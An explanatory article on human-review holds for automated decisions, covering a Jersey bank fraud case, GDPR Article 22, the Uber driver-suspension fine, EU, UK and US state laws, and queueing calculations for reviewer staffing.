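# Mandatory human-review periods for automated decisions, and how exceptions become the rule

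## What is a mandatory human-review period?

A mandatory human-review period is a rule that keeps an automated decision from taking effect until a person has looked at it, or that gives a person a fixed time to stop it. An automated decision is one that software produces and puts into effect without a person deciding the case. Organisations usually automate decisions to make them faster, and a review period gives up some of that speed for a chance to catch mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that automated decisions can come from ordinary programmed rules as well as from AI.

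### A payment on hold

On 8 April 2025 a customer of NatWest International in Jersey sent £1,075 online as the deposit on a rental property. Banks' computers normally execute such payments without an employee looking at them, but the bank's fraud software flagged this one. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Decision* on the customer's later complaint calls her Ms T and records what happened next.

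The trigger was the amount and the fact that she had never paid this account before. Customers rarely learn more than that. In another NatWest case, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that the bank keeps its detection algorithms secret because fraudsters would use them to get round the checks.

A review period, or hold, is a set time during which an automated decision has no effect, so that a person can review it. A bank that holds a payment also has to tell the customer, and this step can go wrong too. When Smile, a brand of The Co-operative Bank, held a £5,000 transfer in February 2025, it emailed the customer and asked her to call. She didn't recognise the parent company's name and took the email for junk. The money came back to her account five days later. The Financial Ombudsman Service thought the transfer would have gone through within a day if she had called. Her payment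 was a false positive, a legitimate case that the system wrongly flags and holds.

Ms T spoke by phone to an employee on the fraud team on 9 April. The employee asked what the payment was for, how she had received the account details and whether she had confirmed them. She answered that she had met the landlord in person and had a copy of the landlord's passport. The employee warned her that she would lose the whole sum if this was a scam. She wanted to go ahead, and the bank released the money.

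It was a scam. On 14 April she learned that the supposed landlord had let the property to someone else and would not pay her back. By then the receiving account was empty. Her first complaint to the bank had been about the delay.

NatWest ran this check under its own procedures. Jersey's banking code requires systems to guard against financial crime, but the ombudsman cites no rule that prescribes this hold. The UK's power to delay suspicious payments, which does not extend to Jersey, is also optional for banks, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Strictly, a review period is mandatory only when the operator cannot choose to skip it. A voluntary hold works the same way, so Ms T's £1,075 can still serve as an example for comparing rules.

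### The five choices

Whoever writes a rule like this has to settle which decisions to hold and for how long, who reviews them, what happens if the time runs out, and who may waive the wait.

**Which decisions.** A rule can hold every decision, every decision above some threshold, or only the ones that software or staff have flagged. NatWest's system took the last approach. Singapore's major retail banks also have a threshold, set out in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within 24 hours, the bank holds or rejects the transfer that crossed the threshold and every later one. Ms T's deposit could not have crossed that threshold by itself. The threshold is deliberately high because a lower one would produce too many false alerts, according to the Association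 of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). A threshold can also be a level of impact. Canada's directive for federal institutions requires a human to make the final decision only for systems at its two highest impact levels, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes. This first choice has the largest effect on a rule's coverage, which is the share of all relevant decisions that people actually hold and review.

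Ms T waited a day. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the UK power to hold a payment lasts, at most, until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. Counted from Tuesday 8 April, that would have been Monday 14 April, the day Ms T discovered the fraud. A hold of the full UK length might therefore have saved her money, although a fraudster still waiting for payment might have kept up the pretence for longer. However, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) tells banks to pay as soon as their enquiries show that they should. Once it had Ms T's answers, a UK bank would probably also have released the money on 9 April.

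Some holds last much longer. In Singapore, police can restrict a person's bank account for 30 days if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer, and can extend the order up to five times, for a total of about six months (The Star, *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts*, 2025). They seem to use the power sparingly. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) counts 12 orders up to 15 February 2026.

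A bank employee reviewed Ms T's payment. The employee's only source of information was Ms T, whom the fraudster had already convinced. Asking the receiving bank might have turned up something Ms T could not have known.

The reviewer must also have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, a legal test known as meaningful human involvement. A review is nominal if someone signs off without really examining the case, even though the sign-off meets the form of the rule. Another common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Neither problem explains what happened to Ms T. The ombudsman found the employee's questions relevant and tailored, but after a reasonable conversation the employee dismissed the software's warning, which was correct.

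The **default on expiry** determines whether a decision takes effect or lapses if nobody has finished the review in time. This distinction in engineering dates back at least to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces the scale. At level 5, the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 6, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a restricted time. Shneiderman thinks the scale is a poor guide to design because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control, but levels 5 and 6 do correspond to the two defaults.

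If Ms T had missed the call, the fraudster would have had the money a day later, because the Singapore scheme releases a held payment automatically after 24 hours. Barclays does the reverse. In August 2024 its software flagged a £10,000 transfer because of its size and because the payee was new. The bank could not reach the customer, so it cancelled the payment and blocked his account. That default would have protected Ms T, but this customer was moving money to his own new account elsewhere. He got the block lifted three days later and complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service that he had lost a bonus and a better interest rate, but his complaint failed.

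Rules let decisions skip the hold in two ways. An exemption frees a whole class of decisions in advance. An override lets someone on the spot bypass the hold in a single case, usually because it is urgent. Singapore's banks exempt recurring payments and bills from recognised organisations. They do not let customers pre-approve a payee, but a customer can verify an urgent payment with the bank and have it processed before the 24 hours are up.

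A one-off deposit to a private landlord fits none of those exemptions. If rent deposits were exempt, Ms T's money would have gone straight through, and fraudsters would have a reason to call every payment a rent deposit. An override for urgency has a similar weakness, since a fake landlord only has to tell the victim that another tenant is waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for adding friction to filings such as patent applications, offers a way to limit this problem. It would tie each waiver to an identified applicant and cap the number per period, so that nobody could use waivers to clear filings in bulk.

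### Cooling-off, complaints and oversight

Laws and companies often promise "human review" and mean something other than a hold.

Singapore's 24-hour wait is a cooling-off period. It gives the customer what the Association of Banks in Singapore calls a "cognitive break" to reconsider and cancel, but nobody at the bank has to examine anything. This can work when the person who gave the instruction might change their mind. It would not have helped Ms T, who still trusted her landlord the next day, and it makes no sense for someone whose loan application a computer rejected, because they have nothing to reconsider.

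After-the-fact review starts only once the decision has taken effect, usually because the affected person complains. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan, after which the customer can phone and ask a person to reconsider. The UK moved further towards this model in 2025. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most solely automated decisions are now lawful there by default, with safeguards that include a right to human intervention and to contest the result. This may be good enough for a refused loan, because the bank can still approve it a week later, but it is less suitable for a payment to a fraudster. The ombudsman ruled on Ms T's case on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the transfer, and the most she could have won by then was compensation from the bank. Organisations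 can also review a sample of past decisions without waiting for complaints, but the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that the harm may already have happened before the review.

There is also a general duty of human oversight, which the same authority defines as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The definition doesn't require a delay before a decision takes effect. A bank could have a supervisor watching fraud alerts all day while every payment went out on time. A hold adds the guarantee that a decision has no effect while someone reviews it.

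### What waiting costs

A hold delays every decision it covers and helps only in the few that are wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on four quantities: the share of held decisions that are wrong (p), the chance that the reviewer notices (r), the loss avoided when that happens (L), and the cost of the delay and of the reviewer's time for each held decision (c). A hold pays for itself when

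p × r × L > c

In Britain, victims lost £459.7 million in 2023 to scams in which they authorised the payment themselves, according to a figure cited by HM Treasury. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an independent opinion on the government's cost estimates, reports that between 2.7 and 16.4 million payments raise a possible fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. That implies a total of nearly seven billion payments. If these are annual numbers, holding every payment could save at most about 7 pence per payment, while holding only the flagged ones could save at most £28 to £170 per payment held, depending on how many are flagged. The real savings would be smaller, because software misses some scams and reviewers let others through, as happened with Ms T. A day's delay on every wage and rent payment surely costs people more than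 7 pence each, which helps explain why almost nobody proposes to hold every payment.

The cost of delay, c, varies widely. When Halifax's software blocked a payment to a holiday company in February 2025, the bank removed the block within an hour of the customer contacting it. He complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but he had mostly lost some time on the phone. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand customer who wanted to move $500,000 to buy gold and said he paid more because the exchange rate shifted while his bank checked for fraud. UK banks that use the delay power must cover interest and charges that the delay causes, but the Financial Conduct Authority reads this narrowly, so they don't have to compensate customers for missed investments.

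In the most urgent cases, delay makes a decision useless. A drug for a patient whose heart has stopped is no help an hour later. Shneiderman places pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and airbags among the systems that leave no time for a person to intervene, so safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Courts face a similar problem with urgent interim relief. *Flow-by-Flow* accepts that such proceedings need exemptions or priority lanes, and would define these by the formal type of proceeding, so that nobody has to judge the content of a case to decide how fast it moves.

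A rule can sometimes reduce the harm of a delay to an inconvenience. The same proposal sets the legal date of a filing at the moment the applicant submits it, so an inventor may wait longer for a patent office to process an application but does not lose priority to a rival who filed later. Singapore's banks do something similar on a small scale by continuing to pay interest on money they are holding.

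### Why rules often hold only the harmful decisions

Many rules reduce delays by holding only decisions that go against the person concerned. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for software that ranks households for humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but states that "it may not reject anyone on its own."

The reason for holding refusals but not approvals is that the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. A wrong refusal harms a household that may have no savings to live on while it appeals, and may not know that it can appeal. A wrong approval harms the organisation, which has records and staff and can often correct the error later. Holding approvals would also make every eligible household wait for help that nobody disputes.

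This principle needs care because approvals can also do harm. With payments, the harmful decision is the approval, as when the bank hurt Ms T by doing what she asked. Where aid is scarce, approving one household can mean that another goes without, so reviewing only refusals will miss some of the people harmed by a mistake. A family waiting for review also receives nothing, and if nobody limits the wait, it eventually affects them the same way as a refusal.

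## What do current laws on automated decisions require before a decision takes effect?

Most general laws on automated decisions do not require a delay before a decision takes effect. They let the affected person ask for human review afterwards, or they regulate only decisions made without human involvement. A few require a person to act before the decision takes effect, but none of the laws in this table specifies how long that review must last.

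| Law | Does a person have to act before the decision takes effect? | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Contracts, legal authorisation, explicit consent |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Some policing, migration, border and asylum uses |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | Yes, to suspend or close a worker's account | Covers platform work only |
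| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Usually not | Stricter rules protect sensitive data |
| California: SB 947 | Yes, if an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss | Some union agreements, some federal defence and aviation work |
| California: privacy rules | Not if the business offers a human appeal | Smaller businesses, some hiring and admissions tools |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | No, review follows on request | Fraud prevention, most health care, many insurers |
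| Canada: federal directive | Yes, at the two highest impact levels | Lower-impact decisions |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as an automatic loan refusal does. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it.

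A company can comply with Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision. The article sets no minimum time for this, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 rule out nominal review and require the person to consider all the relevant data.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The 2018 guidelines illustrate the contract exception with a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. Staff could not practically read them all, so the employer may need software to reject the unsuitable ones. This is a sensible reading of "necessary", but it weakens the ban most where there are the most decisions to review, because volume alone can justify skipping human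 review.

When a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or it has received many. Article 22 of the GDPR does not suspend the decision in the meantime. If the company relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must include its own safeguards.

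### Uber's automatic suspensions

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. Some drivers said that the company's software had shut them out of their accounts. The case passed to the Dutch Data Protection Authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. On 17 August 2026 it fined the company another €824,990,000 over the suspensions. This was the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR.

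The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 French complainants and dates the incidents to 2018–2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, typical grounds were taking a needless detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation and, the Dutch authority found, sometimes to permanent deactivation. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also penalised Uber for telling drivers too little about the decisions.

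The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers suddenly lost their income and that a computer should not make decisions with such major consequences on its own. She did not call for a waiting period. But the infringement was that no person took part in the decision, and a later appeal cannot correct that. In the authority's view, someone at Uber should have reviewed each case before the software locked the driver out.

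Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such an account permanently without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* closes accounts permanently by software alone. The courts may have to decide which is right. In 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that human involvement in some of Uber's fraud deactivations was little more than symbolic.

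Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But the driver count covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

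### What this means for fast anti-fraud suspensions

Uber's most interesting argument is probably that the suspensions were brief, because a suspension for suspected fraud is itself a sort of hold. The software freezes the account, and a person can work out later what happened. The company considers this provisional, but the driver loses income from the first minute. If the decision survives the appeal, a company in the EU can't assume that an automatic freeze is a neutral pause outside Article 22.

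Banks could face the same problem. Delaying a £1,075 deposit by a day, as NatWest did with Ms T's, is probably not significant enough to trigger Article 22, but blocking someone's only account for three weeks might be. However, banks are better placed than ride-hailing companies to use the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which EU or national law may allow automated decisions, and banks work under detailed laws on financial crime. A ride-hailing company that relied on this exception would have to find a law that covers its suspensions.

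A platform not covered by such a law could have staff on duty at all hours to confirm each suspension before it takes effect. The software could also take a smaller step. For a suspected detour, it could withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working until someone has checked the route. By waiting, the company risks at most a few more padded fares. On-call reviewers would be most useful for accusations that a driver has attacked a passenger, which are much harder to leave in a queue.

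The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for this kind of work. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It makes no exception for suspected fraud. The platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

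### The AI Act's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. In most cases, the Act does not require a decision to wait for their review. A lender could meet these requirements with software that refuses applications automatically, as long as a trained employee can step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal.

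Article 14 makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so the default protects the person on camera. The Act sets no time for this check.

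EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check on the ground that it is disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of this technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A country that used the exemption fully would keep the check mainly for private operators and other public bodies.

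The obligations for these high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU digital law, which would postpone the obligations to 2 December 2027 at the latest. That proposal did not change the wording of Article 14. A companion proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which full automation is allowed, and would let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. Currently a company has to explain why it could not reasonably have used a person, and under the proposal it would have much less reason to give that explanation. Neither proposal would add a waiting period.

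### Britain's reversal of the default

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate an ordinary significant decision. Under Article 22C, it must still inform people and offer human intervention on request, but it can do both after the decision has taken effect.

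The Uber case would therefore look quite different in Britain, where a platform could suspend a driver automatically for suspected fraud and comply with these articles if it explained the decision and offered prompt access to a human. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. Article 22B allows full automation of those decisions only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law requires it and there is also a substantial public interest.

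Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. These regulations need Parliament's approval, but not a new Act. If ministers decided that a clerk's quick confirmation was meaningful involvement in some class of cases, the safeguards would no longer apply to that class, even though the decisions would be made in the same way as before.

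### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), which would have regulated automated dismissals, passed both houses in September 2025. The governor vetoed it on 13 October, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 7*. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced it, then introduced SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which will apply from 1 July 2027.

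The final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it *primarily*, a human must first corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. Along with the decision, the employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output.

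This rule does require review before a decision takes effect, and its default favours the employee. Its weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate the system's output with the same data that went into it, as well as with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's actual work. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow picking because a faulty scanner missed half of the items. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the scanner log will find that it matches, and would need another source, such as the supervisor's account, to discover the error.

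The bill also became narrower in the legislature. In March 2026 it covered "disciplinary, termination, or deactivation decisions", according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's analysis, *SB 947* (2026). The duties in the final version cover only discipline and dismissal, and they protect employees. The word "deactivation" remains in one clause about the burden of proof, apparently left over from the earlier draft. The change matters to people like the Uber drivers because another California law, Proposition 22, treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors rather than employees.

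A union agreement can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with certain federal requirements for aircraft development, defence, national security and space. It does not exempt urgent cases, and it is unclear whether suspending someone during an investigation counts as discipline. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and employees may also be able to recover damages. For a large employer, the penalty might well be cheaper than a careful review, which would make damages the more important deterrent.

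From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations cover a wider range of automated decisions, including those on loans, housing, education and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must tell people in advance and either let them opt out of the automated process, so that a human is involved before the decision, or let them appeal to a human afterwards. I expect most high-volume businesses to prefer offering an appeal, since only some of the people they refuse will use it.

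### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, covers any technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the decision. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must explain the technology's role. The person affected can then ask for meaningful human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

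The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes their main presumption. If a system scores or ranks a candidate and the employer reviews the score before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the outcome. In the rules' example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that independent work, whereas a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate can't.

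To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. That time requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a minimum review time. A record of deciding against the system's output also helps. Employers do not have to meet this standard. If they don't, the law covers the tool and they owe rejected candidates an explanation and a possible review, but the rejection still takes effect immediately.

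The Act's exemptions are broad. It excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, cybersecurity and controls on money laundering, and its employment provisions cover only employer-employee relationships. Both limits would probably exclude an Uber-style fraud suspension. Most health-care organisations and many insurers are exempt because other laws already regulate them. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an additional full-time post.

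In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general kept the January date, which leaves about six weeks. Employers may get longer in practice. Staney reports that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

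### Deadlines for reviews, but not for decisions

When these laws set a time limit, it usually starts after the decision. Under Colorado's rules, an organisation must finish a requested review within 45 days. A job applicant rejected on 4 January 2027 might receive the explanation on 3 February, ask for a review the same day and get the result on 20 March. The Act does not require the employer to keep the job open until then.

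Some narrower rules set a fixed limit on holds, such as the UK rule that allows a suspicious payment to be delayed for up to four business days. A legislature can estimate how long a bank needs to call a customer, but it would struggle to find one period that suits a mortgage, a dismissal and a school place. A law can avoid this problem by requiring a human decision but setting no period, as some US states do for insurers' refusals of medical treatment. Without a set period, however, a reviewer can approve a decision in seconds, and someone may wait months for a benefit.

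Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest of its four impact levels. Decisions are placed at those levels partly because their effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, while effects at the two lower levels are brief or likely to be reversible. The directive doesn't set a review time for any level, so an applicant's wait depends on how many officials the department assigns to the work.

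## How many reviewers would a hold need, and how long would decisions wait?

A hold works only if reviewers finish cases at least as fast as the software sends them. The time they need each day is a simple product:

reviewer-hours = decisions × share held × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a day. If the lender holds 2% of them and each review takes 15 minutes, it needs 50 reviewer-hours a day. Few people can examine cases for a whole shift, so at six productive hours each, the lender would need nine reviewers.

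### India's instant payments

The numbers are much larger for the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system. It carried 22.64 billion payments in March 2026, about 730 million a day, according to data from its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, reported in Lokmat Times' *UPI records 22.64 billion transactions in March 2026*. If banks held one payment in a thousand for a five-minute review, they would need about 10,100 reviewers.

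| Share held | Payments held per day | Reviewer-hours per day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 730 million | 60.8 million | 10.1 million |
| 1% | 7.3 million | 608,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.1% | 730,000 | 60,800 | 10,100 |
| 0.01% | 73,000 | 6,080 | 1,010 |
| 0.001% | 7,300 | 608 | 101 |

Nobody could staff a review of every payment. If India reviewed only flagged payments, at the British alert rates of 0.04% to 0.24%, it would need between 4,100 and 24,300 reviewers. Ten thousand reviewers would be expensive, but not absurd for a system with over 500 million users.

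These are the reviewers at work on a given day, so with five-day weeks the banks would have to employ 40% more. They would also need more reviewers as the number of payments grows. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) puts the November average at 824 million payments a day, which would take 1,300 more reviewers than in March, eight months earlier. Cutting the review to one minute would reduce the March figure to about 2,000 reviewers, but a minute is too short to phone the customer, which is how NatWest checked Ms T's payment.

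### Why cases wait even when there are enough reviewers

Those 10,100 reviewers could handle an average day only if they were never idle. But cases arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one.

What matters is the load, the share of the reviewers' available time that incoming cases take up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a study of software that passes uncertain cases to experts, calculates it as

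load = (decisions per hour × share held) ÷ (reviewers × reviews each can finish per hour)

At a load of 100% or more, the queue grows without limit. Below that, the simplest queueing model has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around an average. It gives

average time to a decision = average review time ÷ (1 − load)

For a five-minute review, this means:

| Load | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
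|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4 |
| 95% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 99 |

When reviewers are busy 80% of the time, a case takes five times as long from arrival to decision as the review itself, and at 95% it takes twenty times as long. Idle time keeps the queue short, so a manager who cuts staff because reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day will make cases wait longer.

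The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of cases in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays. At 80% load, 9.6 cases arrive per hour and each stays for 25 minutes, so the system holds four cases on average. The law also applies to fixed-length holds. India's central bank has proposed a pause of up to an hour on some high-value transfers, according to NDTV's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Pause For High-Value UPI Payments*. If banks paused 730,000 payments a day for an hour each, about 30,000 would be on hold at any moment.

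Reviewers who share one queue do much better than reviewers who each have their own. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the standard formula for this case:

average wait before review = chance that all reviewers are busy ÷ (combined review rate − arrival rate)

At 95% load, the wait is about eight minutes with ten reviewers and 95 minutes with one. A national pool of thousands could therefore run close to full load while traffic stayed predictable, but a small bank with one fraud specialist on the night shift could not. A large pool loses some of this advantage if it has to split cases by language or expertise.

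Uneven cases also lengthen the wait. The formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to teams checking AI output is

average wait before review = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time

where v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If every review takes exactly five minutes, v is zero and the wait at 80% load is 10 minutes. If 95% of reviews take three minutes and the rest take 43, the average is still five minutes, but the wait rises to about 40.

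Mistakes that get past a reviewer add to this unevenness because they come back later as complaints, as Ms T's payment did. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts reduce the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, including later corrections. But because an occasional long correction delays every task behind it, tasks still wait longer than they would with purely manual work unless the manual team's load is above about 76%.

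### Surges

Suppose a fraud team can review 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 950. A new scam then doubles the intake for three days, and the team falls 2,700 cases behind. After the surge, it can clear only 50 backlogged cases a day, so it needs 54 days to catch up. If the team normally received 800 cases a day, the same three-day doubling would leave it 1,800 cases behind, and it would catch up in nine days.

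The busier team's load still averages only about 96% over a year, so an annual report would make staffing look sufficient. Background checks on American gun buyers surged like this in 2020. Fraudsters could also cause a surge on purpose by sending many odd-looking small payments to hide the one they care about.

Limiting reviewers' hours protects them from overwork but doesn't limit how long people wait for decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* includes such a limit in its plan for patent and other filings, and shows that the backlog stays bounded if there is a fixed cap on how far total incoming work can exceed total capacity over any run of days. If incoming work exceeds capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit.

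An overloaded operator can slow the software down or review less of what it does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. If the load exceeded that limit, the operator would have to delay the AI agents' actions, pause the low-priority agents or add reviewers. The system in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* instead keeps the queue short by tolerating more errors when reviewers are scarce, so that it refers fewer cases to them. If a surge consists of a new kind of fraud, the share of cases reviewed will fall just when the software is least reliable, and a regulator who checks only waiting times won't notice.

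Reviewers may make a similar adjustment themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo predict that rational reviewers will check less as the queue gets longer if they weigh each check against the delay it causes for everyone else. In one calculation, as risky drafts become more common, the reviewer goes from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than a 33% chance. These are predictions, not measurements of real reviewers. Tiredness could also make reviewers less accurate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes in its model that human reviewers are always right, and suggests that future work should test whether a long backlog makes them less accurate.

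### Most held payments would be legitimate

Even an accurate filter mostly holds legitimate payments if fraud is rare enough. *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (Ministry of Finance, India, 2025) counts 1.264 million reported frauds in the financial year 2024–25. UPI carried 185.9 billion payments that year, according to *Nearly 55.5 crore users onboarded on UPI by June* (IANS, 2026), so there was about one reported fraud per 147,000 payments.

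Imagine a filter that flags 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate payments. These error rates are illustrative. On a day with 730 million payments, about 4,960 would be fraudulent, and the filter would flag 4,470 of them. It would also flag 730,000 legitimate payments. The share of held payments that are really fraudulent is

frauds flagged ÷ (frauds flagged + false positives) = 4,470 ÷ 734,470

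or about one in 164. A reviewer who handled 72 cases a day would see a fraud roughly every two days.

If the filter wrongly flagged a tenth as many legitimate payments, one in 17 held payments would be fraudulent. For half of them to be fraudulent, the filter could wrongly flag only about six legitimate payments per million. Some victims never report fraud, so the true fraud rate is probably higher. But even if it were ten times as high, only about one in 17 payments held by the original filter would be fraudulent.

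The reported rate has also been falling, from about ten per million in 2023–24. The payments corporation already supplies banks with AI models that decline suspicious transactions, so the remaining frauds are presumably those that look most like ordinary payments. Catching 90% of those with a new filter might be hard.

### When a hold pays for itself

The break-even condition is still that the error rate, the reviewer's catch rate and the loss avoided multiply to more than the cost (p × r × L > c). Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of the same form for deciding which AI drafts to check. It is often more useful to solve for the error rate:

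p > c ÷ (r × L)

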